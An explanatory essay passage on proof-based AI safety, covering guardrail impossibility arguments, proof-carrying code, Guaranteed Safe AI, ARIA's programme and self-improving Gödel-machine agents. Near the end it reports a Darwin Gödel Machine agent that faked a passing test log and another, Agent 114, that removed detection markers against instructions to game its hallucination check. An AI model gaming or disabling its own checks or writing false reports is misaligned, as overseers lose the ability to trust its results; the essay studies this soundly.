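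For example, a car might be required to keep a gap at least as long as its braking distance, a kind of rule that Hasan mentions. The braking distance is v²/2a for a speed v and a deceleration a. At 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, it is 400/10 = 40 metres. Suppose the car decides to keep a gap of 55 metres, and the record of this decision also contains a camera image of a million random bits.

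The image gives the record a high complexity, and for large n, T cannot prove that the complexity is above n. But the rule does not mention the image. To prove that the decision complies, T only has to calculate that the braking distance is 40 metres and that 55 is more than 40. The same calculation works for every other record, whatever its image contains. So a fixed verifier can certify every compliant decision under this rule, at any level of complexity, which contradicts Hasan's conclusion. The example also meets his assumption that compliant records make up at least a fixed share of all texts of infinitely many lengths, if the speed, the gap and the rule take up a fixed number of bits, since the rest of the record can be anything.

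Hasan recommends that an AI attach a proof of compliance to each output. The advice is good, but it would be useless if his conclusion were true. He defines certification as the existence of a proof in T, so an output that could not be certified would have no proof in T to attach.

Some rules have compliant cases that T cannot certify. Suppose the AI submits programs, and the rule requires them to run forever. If a sound T could prove every compliant case, running each program while searching T's proofs would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. T must therefore miss some cases. This limit arises because the rule concerns endless behaviour, not because the programs are complex.

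Hasan names Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) as a key inspiration. Apostol Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and writes about guardrails, the filters that block forbidden requests to a language model. He claims that for any policy there are prompts that get past it and make the model give out forbidden information. His proof contains the same slip as Hasan's. The theorem concerns truths about forbidden prompts, and the one his guardrail cannot verify is that every program that outputs a certain prompt is longer than n. But the guardrail has to recognise that the prompt is forbidden, which it may do without verifying how long those programs are.

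A guardrail that accepts only ten approved prompts blocks every forbidden prompt. Vassilev's argument still applies to it, because it cannot prove that long random prompts have high complexity. Such a guardrail would make the model nearly useless, however, and useful guardrails have a harder task.

Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for real models, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. In one case of the proof, the statement about program length is false for every prompt. He treats this case as support for the theorem because the guardrail does not verify the statement. But a guardrail should not verify a false statement, so this case does not show that there is a true statement it cannot verify, which is what the theorem claims.

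His practical argument is stronger than his proof. He points out that ordinary language is ambiguous, so a request to show how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. He also cites tests in which prompt attacks on AI agents nearly always succeeded. These are reasons to expect guardrails to fail, and his advice to keep searching for new attacks and updating the rules doesn't depend on the theorem.

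### Checking one's reading of the rules

Young (2026), in *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, asks how long it would take an AI to check that it has understood its instructions. Some developers train models on a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language that the model must interpret. Young supposes that each ambiguous term in the list has exactly two possible meanings and that some combinations of meanings conflict. The AI must find out whether any combination avoids all the conflicts.

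His example has three principles, each with two readings. "Be helpful" can mean giving users what they request or serving their best interests. "Be honest" can mean not stating falsehoods or actively correcting misconceptions. "Protect privacy" can mean not sharing data or not recording conversations. Giving users what they request conflicts with not recording conversations, because the AI needs the history to respond well. Correcting misconceptions requires serving users' best interests, since users may not want the correction. Five of the eight combinations of readings satisfy both constraints.

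With n ambiguous terms there are 2^n combinations. Young proves that the general problem is NP-complete, so it is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. He translates 3-SAT, a standard problem from that family, into his own. The task in 3-SAT is to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that every condition in a list is true. In Young's translation, the variables become ambiguous terms and the conditions become restrictions on their meanings.

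The theorem concerns the worst cases among all possible lists of principles, and an outside verifier who has to find a consistent reading faces the same cases. But checking a reading is much easier than finding one. If the AI presents a reading, an outsider only has to check that it meets each restriction. Young's result therefore gives some support to having an AI search for a reading and a simple program check it.

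Young infers that an AI which answers a complex question of interpretation within a few seconds cannot have verified its reading completely. This doesn't follow for any particular constitution. Three principles need only eight checks, many longer lists have a structure that makes them easy to check, and developers could do the work once, before anyone uses the model. Finding a consistent reading, the problem Young studies, is also easier than verifying alignment. His own example has five consistent readings, and an AI that finds one has not shown that its developers intended that reading or that it will act on it.

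### Written programs and trained networks

The general reply to impossibility results of this kind is that engineers can choose which program to build, as with the gate or the verified theorem provers. An AI that writes programs can likewise run only those it can prove safe. It will also refuse some safe programs, as Gumbau Mezquita notes about systems that require a proof before each action, and this is the real drawback of relying on proof.

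The usual reply is that nobody writes a modern AI model to make its safety provable. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and provability is not part of the score. The resulting network is a single program, so Rice's theorem does not show that its safety is unprovable. But there is no reason to expect a short proof, because no engineer arranged the numbers to make one possible.

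This rejoinder is a strong practical objection, but it isn't a theorem. A trained network that reads a text of limited length and produces one word is a finite system that always halts, so Gumbau Mezquita's concession applies to it. In principle, one could try every input, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 words or word fragments and texts of 1,000 of them, there are about 10^4699 inputs. Faster methods exist, but they need so much computation that they are limited to much smaller networks or simpler properties.

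Designers can also leave the network unproved and prove something about the software around it. Hasan notes that engineers already put safety filters and rule checkers around the learned parts of vehicles. The proof about file F took this approach and made no assumptions about the planner. The approach requires designers to specify what the surrounding software should count as a violation. They can do this for a filename or a braking distance, but nobody has written an exact test for whether a paragraph of advice will help someone commit a crime.

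## A proof from the AI, checked by a small outside program

The software around an untrusted network can be short enough for people to understand every line, which suggests an outside certifier that needs no extra logical strength. The AI finds a proof that its program, answer or plan is acceptable, and a small program checks the proof. The checker can be far less capable than the AI, but it must be correct, simple enough for people to inspect, and out of the AI's reach.

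Computer scientists first developed this approach for untrusted code. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee of Carnegie Mellon University considered packet filters, small programs that users install in the core of an operating system to select incoming network messages. A bad filter running there could read or overwrite any of the machine's memory. Under their scheme, proof-carrying code, the machine's owner publishes a safety rule, for example that a filter may read only the message it is examining and write only to its own workspace. The filter's author sends the filter with a proof that it obeys the rule. The receiving machine uses the filter's code to work out what must be proved, then checks that the attached proof establishes it. Hasan's advice to attach a proof of compliance to each AI output follows the same pattern.

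The owner doesn't need to know anything about the author. If someone tampers with the filter on the way, the statement to prove changes with the code. The machine then rejects the filter unless the old proof also proves the new statement, in which case the altered filter is safe too.

### Why checking is easier

Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. If there are ten plausible next lines at every point in a hundred-line proof, there are 10^100 possible texts to search, but a checker reads only the hundred lines it is given.

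In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking the proof to confirming that it is a needle. They say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a formal proof, so people need to understand only that code, not the proof. Bugs found in Lean in 2026 show that even a well-tested checker can contain mistakes, but a few hundred lines are much easier to get right than a large AI system.

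### Models that prove their answers

A model that gets 99 per cent of a test right may still get a particular question wrong. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, therefore trained a model to prove each answer to a verifier, a hand-written program for one kind of question. The model gives an answer, the verifier may send follow-up questions, and then the verifier accepts or rejects the answer. Computer scientists call this exchange an interactive proof and call the model the prover.

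The verifier's guarantees hold for every question. Some prover can always get the correct answer accepted, and no prover can get a wrong answer accepted with more than a small probability, called the soundness error, even if it has read the verifier's code and has unlimited computing power. The trained model's guarantee is only an average over questions drawn at random from a given distribution. The verifier accepts its answers to these questions with at least a stated probability. If the verifier accepts 96 per cent of the model's answers and has a soundness error of 1 per cent, the model is right at least 95 per cent of the time.

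In the experiment, a small network with 6.3 million parameters computed the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. For 1,071 and 462, the answer is 21. The proof is a pair of multipliers, here −3 and 7, because −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. The verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers and that the sum equals 21. Anything that divides both 1,071 and 462 also divides that sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 21. If a model outputs 7 instead, no multipliers can support that answer, because every such sum is a multiple of 21. The soundness error is therefore zero, and one round without follow-up questions is enough.

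Amit and colleagues compared several ways of training the network and tested its proofs on 1,000 new pairs of numbers.

| What the network learned from | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Examples, then practice with the verifier's verdict as the reward | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples with intermediate steps written out | 98.6% | 96.0% |

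At these rates, the best prover would answer about 986 of 1,000 questions correctly and prove 960 of its answers. A user who accepts only proved answers would discard 26 correct ones but never act on a wrong one. The network trained only on answers would be right about 998 times, but the user could not tell which two answers were wrong.

Euclid's method already finds the divisor quickly and reliably, so nobody needs a network for this task. The experiment shows that a network can learn to produce proofs along with its answers. Extending this to other tasks takes human work, because each task needs its own verifier and a proof that the verifier is sound. Amit and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each task. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points to the reliance on hand-written verifiers and trains the verifiers as well, but a trained verifier comes with no proof that it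 is sound.

The name "self-proving" could mislead. The model proves a fact about two numbers and nothing about itself.

### Twenty rounds

Some verifiers occasionally accept a false claim, but repeating the check reduces the risk. Suppose an AI claims that a table C is the product of two tables A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying A and B by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s Rusins Freivalds found a faster check. The verifier picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. Each of the three products takes only a million multiplications.

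The two sides always agree if C is correct, but if C has a wrong entry, say in column 7, they disagree for at least half of the possible lists r. This is because two lists that differ only in the seventh digit give different gaps between the two sides in the row with the error, so the sides can agree for at most one of those lists.

A false claim therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, two independent rounds with probability at most 1/4, and 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. The 20 rounds take 60 million multiplications, still far fewer than a billion.

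The AI must not know the lists before it commits to C, or it could choose a wrong C that passes all 20. The verifier should also account for repeated attempts. An AI that submits a million false claims, each of which passes with that probability, has about a 61 per cent chance of getting at least one accepted. With 40 rounds instead of 20, that chance falls to about one in a million.

Rounds with a human verifier are rarely independent, because a person who misses an error once will probably miss it again. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies verifiers who make mistakes. It describes earlier guarantees for people questioning a language model as relying on an ideal verifier and independent rounds. If 1% of false claims exploit a permanent blind spot in the verifier, at least 1% will get through, however many rounds there are.

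Amit and colleagues cite Adi Shamir's 1992 result that interactive proofs exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve using an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But the prover in that theorem may need unlimited computing power, which no AI has. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes basing AI safety on "doubly-efficient" proofs, in which an honest prover, like the verifier, needs only a feasible amount of computation.

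### Changes that carry proofs

*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies proof-checking to programs that rewrite themselves. A person or a language model proposes a change with evidence for it, and a small gate checks the evidence and accepts or rejects the change. In the main example, the evidence is a proof in Lean, and the program being changed is an interpreter, which runs other programs.

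This interpreter lets a running program change the rule for applying a function. In its notation, (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2. The expression (2 3 4) normally has no value, because 2 is not a function. One proposed change makes a number multiply whatever follows it, so that (2 3 4) becomes 24. The gate accepts this change because it comes with a proof that existing programs still give the same results, a condition Amin calls conservative extension. For example, (+ 1 2) is still 3. Another proposed change would double every numerical result, turning (+ 1 2) into 6. No proof of the condition exists for this change, so the gate rejects it before it takes effect.

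If each change preserves all earlier results, a series of a thousand changes preserves them too. The gate never has to rely on a proof it hasn't checked, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise. Amin also allows programs to change the gate's own policy if the change passes another gate one level up. This raises the harder questions about reflection, and Amin lists the proof theory of repeated reflection as an open problem.

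The condition protects old behaviour but barely constrains new behaviour. A change that made (2 3 4) equal 9 would satisfy the condition as well as the one that makes it equal 24, so anyone who wants multiplication has to include it in the specification.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Divisors and interpreters exist inside a computer, but Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for AI systems that act on the outside world. They think tests alone cannot give enough confidence in the most dangerous of these systems. Their approach, Guaranteed Safe AI, combines a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The verifier supplies a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

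Suppose an AI controller operates the inlet valve of a water tank with a capacity of 100 litres. Once a minute it opens or closes the valve, which adds 5 litres a minute while open. People may draw off as much water as they like. These facts are the world model, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. The tank starts with 50 litres, and the controller always closes the valve when the tank contains 90 litres or more.

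The level then never rises above 95. When it is below 90, one minute adds at most 5 litres. From 90 to 95, the valve is closed, so the level cannot rise. The statement "the level is at most 95" is a certificate. An AI might have to search for it, but a short program can check that it is true at the start, that every step preserves it, and that it rules out an overflow.

This proof covers the full range of possible water use instead of predicting how much people will use. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend treating human behaviour this way because they doubt that a model of it can be both accurate and understandable.

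They grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Weak grades | Middle grades | Strong grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0 to 5) | No explicit model (0), or a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (1) | Learned models tested against human-made ones (2), or models that human experts have fully audited (3) | A model proved to be a sound simplification of physics (4), or a proof that holds in all possible worlds (5) |
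| Specification (0 to 7) | None (0), the intuitions of human judges (1), or ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets (2) | Hand-written rules for limited properties (3), or logic that relies on trained networks for human concepts (4) | Hand-written rules for comprehensive safety (6), or everything people might want in every context (7) |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | No guarantee (0), or improvised tests (1) | Automated searches for failures, without access to the system's internal states (4) or with it (5) | A guaranteed upper limit on the probability of failure (9), with a proof short enough for people to read (10) |

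They want a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. At level 8, a search that stops after a limited time still gives a known bound on how much it has not covered. A constitution that a language model interprets is a level 2 specification, and the rule about the tank is level 3.

In 2023 two of the co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had already proposed extending proofs down to the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a plan in which engineers would start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors that provably meet their specifications and reveal tampering, then build larger systems from them. The plan responds to attacks that have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace trained networks with ordinary, checkable programs where possible, and use AI to write those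 programs or extract them from the networks.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body, has backed this approach with £59 million through a programme that Dalrymple first directed. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

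ARIA has since changed its plans. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, explains that frontier AI advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI models but moved it to software tools. In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said he expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary skills soon anyway, and would probably have funded none of the applicants.

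ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The agency says on the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, that events disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This matters for the gatekeeper plan because a gatekeeper cannot restrain a model that anyone can run without one.

By mid-2026 the programme had produced mostly groundwork, and ARIA had not reported a frontier model working behind a gatekeeper. ARIA was building and testing an open-source toolkit to help AI agents write formal models and proofs. One team had interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes. A call for teams to verify or attack security-critical software was open until 1 July. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration had been a formally verified firewall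 for infrastructure such as power grids. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. Ammann cites an earlier US military research programme in which verified components, such as the operating-system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But proof methods have scaled poorly to larger systems, and ARIA is betting that AI will change this.

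Ammann also points out that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in question. Proof-carrying code provides this by deriving the statement to be proved from the code that the machine is about to run. A customer who uses an AI model over the internet never sees its code, so they need some other evidence.

### How far proofs about networks reach

Now suppose a trained network controls the valve. The proof about the tank needs one fact about the network, that it closes the valve at every level from 90 to 95 litres. The valve opens whenever the network's output, 1 + p − q, is positive. Here p is the level minus 82, q is the level minus 80, and the network replaces either with 0 if it is negative. Many networks use this replacement step, called ReLU.

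A verifier can't try all of the infinitely many levels from 90 to 95 litres, so it calculates bounds instead. Over this range p lies between 8 and 13 and q between 10 and 15, so the output is at most 1 + 13 − 10 = 4, which is inconclusive because it is positive. The bound is too loose because it combines the value of p at 95 litres with the value of q at 90. If the verifier cuts the range into ten half-litre pieces, the same calculation gives an upper bound of −0.5 on every piece. The network therefore keeps the valve closed throughout the range.

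Ten pieces are enough for one input, but cutting each of 100 inputs into ten pieces gives 10^100 combinations. Better tools avoid much of this cutting, though probably not in every case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so this problem belongs to the same family of hard problems as Young's.

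The result may limit the plan to have an AI find a proof and a small program check it. The NP-complete question is whether some input makes the network misbehave. If one does, that input is a short proof of misbehavior, since anyone can run the network on it and see. But most computer scientists believe that the classes NP and co-NP differ, and if they do, some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any proof system with a fast checker, however capable the AI searching for one.

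Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder still to verify in the worst case. The same critique cites a 2026 result by Bergsträßer and colleagues about a simplified transformer in which each position in a text draws on only one other position at a time. Verifying even simple properties of these networks is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning the memory required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Interactive proofs cannot make the general case tractable, because a fast verifier with a single prover can handle only problems whose memory needs grow polynomially.

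These results concern the hardest cases among all networks. Checking a design against a specification of its behaviour over time is also intractable in the worst case, yet chip designers do it routinely. A developer could also train a network to be easier to verify.

Existing proofs cover small networks or modest properties. Katz and colleagues verified networks of 300 neurons for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Later tools can handle much larger image classifiers, but they usually prove only that tiny changes to the pixels of a particular picture don't change its label, not that the label is right. *Neural Interactive Proofs* reports that Gross and colleagues obtained stronger guarantees in 2024 by examining the inner workings of models, but that their method did not yet scale to harder problems.

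In May 2026, Ammann still thought it might not be feasible to prove directly that a network keeps a power grid stable. She hopes to train networks to find certificates for such systems, which would do the same job as "at most 95" does for the tank.

### The model and the real tank

A common objection to Guaranteed Safe AI is that its proofs cover a model of the world, not the world itself. A real tank can overflow despite a valid proof because rain gets in, its valve sticks open, or its sensor reads 85 when the level is 92.

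Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong at each step. A controller that is provably safe in the model then has at least a 90 per cent chance of being safe in reality over 1,000 steps, but the guarantee falls to about 14 per cent over 20,000 steps. The guarantee is also only as reliable as the 1 in 10,000 figure, which someone has to estimate from evidence.

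They also reply that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply, because the tank's owner can read the assumption that only the valve adds water and fit a lid so that it holds. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a program that checks for readings that contradict the model and switches to a simple backup controller if it finds any.

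Another, less convincing reply is that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's knowledge might be spread across a network that nobody can audit. The AI also needs good predictions only about the situations its plan leads to, whereas a safety proof must cover every situation the specification allows.

Engineers use incomplete models successfully. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory helped bring the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Bridge designers add a safety margin to allow for what their models omit. A similar margin may give less protection against a hostile AI, which might search for what the model omits.

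Such proofs are harder to produce for biology than for bridges. Andrew Dickson objected in 2024 that models of the world will lack the physical and biological detail the proofs need. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree. They accept that even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on the state of human cells, information that physics alone does not provide. They would infer the missing facts from data and treat the remaining uncertainty conservatively. The resulting bound depends on the data, which may be scarce for a new molecule.

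Some facts relevant to a proof of safety may not exist yet. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* gives the example of an AI that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. The work may be harmless today but become dangerous when a new pathogen appears that relies on similar binding. A proof that the work was harmless could have used the best model available at the time and still missed this danger.

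### Who can write the specification?

A proof of alignment also needs a specification of the target. According to the same critique, people disagree about what the target should be, their behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want, and the target changes over time. AI systems may cause some of that change, so an AI that provably satisfies its users' preferences might do so by altering those preferences.

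Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge most of these difficulties. They ask how to specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about what counts as harm. The designers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs.

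Designers often specify something easier to measure than what they want, and a capable AI may then exploit the difference. For example, if the tank's specification says that the sensor never reads more than 100 litres, the AI could satisfy it by disconnecting the sensor.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal target, so the problem is not specific to theirs. This is true of training, which needs something to optimise. It is less true of testing, because a person can often recognise a bad result without having defined "bad" in advance, whereas a proof requires the definition first.

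They also expect AI to help write specifications, for example by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree. This could help a great deal if people make the final choice. If the same AI writes both the specification and the proof, a checker can confirm only that the two match. Ammann accepts that as proofs become easier to produce, people will have to rely more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and part of the ARIA programme studies how people can review these.

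Designers can sometimes avoid the hardest definitions by specifying how the whole system must behave. Nobody can formally define what counts as a pedestrian in a camera image, but engineers can state that a car must not hit anyone. The proof must then account for errors in the camera software.

### Properties that survive

The objections are much weaker against proofs of narrower properties. Dalrymple and colleagues list eight possible applications, which differ greatly in what they require. One is translating a program from the programming language C to Rust so that both versions behave the same way. Both programs are mathematical objects, so the proof needs few assumptions about the world beyond those about the inputs and what an attacker can do. Defining "the same way" can still be difficult when the programs have very different structures.

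A medical agent is at the other extreme. Its specification, to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment, restates what a doctor wants but gives no way to recognise it. Its world model is a model of the human body. A proposed climate agent needs a model of the climate and a definition of a healthy ecosystem.

In DNA synthesis, a small change in wording can move a property from one group to the other. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the machine can compare each order with the list, much as the gate compares each filename with F. Dalrymple and colleagues want an AI to verify that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a limit, which requires a model of how molecules cause disease. The list is much easier to enforce, but a customer might order harmless-looking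 fragments and join them later.

Other proposals in the same paper include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that work only in a certain place, stop after a certain time or can be switched off remotely. A designer can state these properties without defining human values, and a simple outside program can check proofs about the software. The assumptions about the hardware still need inspection and testing. These devices would limit what a misaligned AI could do, but wouldn't make it aligned. A proof that the off switch cuts the power would hold however capable the AI was, but the AI might still persuade the operator not to use the switch.

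## Self-improving programs that moved from proofs to tests

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite will make it more successful over its remaining lifetime. In 2025 another group kept the self-rewriting but replaced the proof with programming tests.

### How the Gödel machine decides

A Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its surroundings, which need not be good, and a proof searcher that runs alongside it. The searcher works from axioms about the hardware, the machine's initial code, the environment and the laws of probability. A further axiom gives the utility function, a formula for what counts as success, such as the total reward the machine can expect before its life ends. The search runs as follows:

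1. The searcher tries out programs that write proofs, and gives shorter programs more time. Such a program can extend a proof only by citing an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what is in the machine's memory, so it cannot write an invalid proof.
2. The program also proposes a rewrite.
3. The searcher checks whether the proof ends in a "target theorem", which states that making the rewrite at a given time yields more expected utility than carrying on with the present code.
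4. If it does, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the searcher.

The machine only has to prove which of the two utilities is higher, not calculate them. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8 pm, the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8.30. Without working out the best route, the machine can prove that leaving now is better than staying.

Schmidhuber proves that any rewrite made this way is "globally optimal". His argument depends on counting the rewrites the present searcher would find later as part of the value of "carrying on". Suppose one rewrite leads to an expected total reward of 110, but the present searcher, if left running, would soon find another that leads to 150. Carrying on is then worth about 150, so the target theorem for the first rewrite is false, and a machine with true axioms will not prove it. The machine therefore never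 takes a small gain that would prevent a larger one within its reach.

The theorem guarantees less than its name suggests. It compares a rewrite only with continuing to search for another, and a machine that never finds a proof satisfies it. Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent, not that they are true. If an axiom misdescribes the environment, the machine may prove that a disastrous rewrite is useful.

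A useful rewrite can also be unsafe. The machine may replace its utility function only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old one, a rule that protects bad utility functions as well as good ones.

### Improvements it must pass over

By Gödel's theorem, some rewrites may be useful even though the axioms can't prove it. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore these, along with any rewrite whose proof would take more time or memory than the machine has. He thinks this shouldn't worry us, because "humans cannot do much either" when a rewrite's usefulness can't be proved.

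People often adopt changes after trying them out, even when they cannot prove that the changes are improvements. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a tool that lets an AI programmer run tests. The tool might help the AI or confuse it, depending on how developers trained the underlying model, and nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer. In practice, this is a more serious limit than Gödel's theorem, because the missing fact is empirical.

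Critics can also object on the basis of the Löbian obstacle, which stops a proof-based agent from approving a successor that reasons as it does. Schmidhuber holds that a proof of the target theorem covers all later rewrites, since the value of a rewrite includes the value of whatever it leads to. He is right, but this makes the proof harder to find. For example, he thinks it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worthwhile. But a faster searcher finds the next rewrite sooner, which is a gain only if that rewrite is an improvement. The machine can prove that the searcher will accept only rewrites that the axioms prove useful, but without the reflection principle it cannot infer that those rewrites will be useful.

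The objection does not apply to every rewrite. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, pressing a lever forever earns the maximum possible reward. The machine can prove that it should stop everything else and press the lever, because no later rewrite could do better. Löb's theorem reduces the number of rewrites that the machine can prove useful, especially those that would improve its ability to improve itself. It does not refute the optimality theorem, which concerns only rewrites that the machine has proved useful.

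Schmidhuber notes that reasoning with probabilities avoids some consistency problems, because a likely event can fail to happen without causing a contradiction. But his machine still acts on theorems about expected utility, so it still lacks the reflection principle. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) proposes estimating and minimising the probability of failure, because ethical properties of an AI are hard to prove.

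### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues, who worked at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI, gave up the proof and measured performance instead. Their program is a coding agent. It consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the main experiment, and Python code that supplies the model with tools and instructions. The agent can rewrite the Python code but not the model. It starts with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. Each round has five steps:

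1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, and more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

The archive therefore includes agents that score worse than their parents. The system favors higher scores when it picks the next parent. If neither agent has working offspring, it is about ten times as likely to pick one that solves half its tasks as one that solves a fifth. To help the system explore, each working child lowers an agent's chances, so after nine such children the better agent has roughly the same chance as the weaker one with none. Two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than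 their own parents, and a rule that required a measured gain at every step would have rejected both.

The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of problems from real Python projects, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. They compared the full system with versions that lacked one of its features, using subsets of the tasks:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
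|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best agent solved 30.7 per cent of the tasks, against 14.2 per cent for the starting agent. The improvements were ordinary engineering, such as editing a few lines instead of replacing a whole file, or making several attempts and choosing the best. Some of them also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved code raised the SWE-bench score from 19 to 59.5 per cent. The code that the system developed for Polyglot transferred less well, gaining only about one percentage point when the researchers switched to Claude models. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and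 cost about 22,000 dollars.

The agents ran in isolated environments, called sandboxes, with time limits and restricted network access. They could change only their own Python code, and the archive recorded every change for people to review. The model that suggested improvements saw the benchmark's private tests, so an agent could in principle have copied answers into its code. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and modifications and found no sign of this or of harmful behaviour.

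These safeguards limit what a bad agent can do during the experiment, but they do not show that an agent is safe, and the score did not measure safety. Zhang and colleagues warn that if benchmarks leave out properties such as safety, misalignment could grow over successive generations.

### Agent 114

The language model sometimes pretended to use its tools. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes an agent that wrote a fake log showing that it had run its tests and that they had all passed. The agent later treated the log as real and concluded that its changes worked.

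Zhang and colleagues ran the system again to see whether it could fix this fault. When an agent used a tool, its code added markers to the record. If the markers also appeared in text the model wrote itself, the model was imitating a tool call, and the agent lost points. An agent could score up to 2 points, one for avoiding imitation and one for actually using tools.

Agent 96 scored 1.67 by partly solving the problem. Its lineage had tried remedies such as deleting invented tool results from the model's text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2 after only two modifications. It had removed the markers from its code, against explicit instructions, so the model could still invent tool results but the check could no longer detect them. The researchers discovered this from the recorded code changes.

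The researchers had hidden the checking function from the agents, and they report that such cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the function. But the function relied on markers in code that the agents could edit.

A test can stand in for a proof of success only if a program cannot easily pass it without achieving the aim. A search that generates many programs and favours high scores will also favour programs that score well without achieving the aim. This can happen even if the searcher does not intend to deceive.

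A proof with the same target would not have prevented this change, because a Gödel machine whose utility function rewarded the absence of markers in the model's text could have proved that removing them was useful. The water-tank controller that satisfies its specification by disconnecting the sensor fails in the same way. A better precaution is to keep the measuring equipment outside the code being tested. This is a reason to want an external certifier, but the certifier would not need a stronger formal system.

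### Later systems and the survival of safety

Most successors try to search for better performance more effectively. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all the agents descended from it. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's developers proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the exact value of this family of agents would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice the system has to estimate that value from tests, so the theorem doesn't restore the Gödel machine's guarantee. The *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares several agents' attempts at the same task before changing their code, whereas earlier systems typically learned from one agent's failure.

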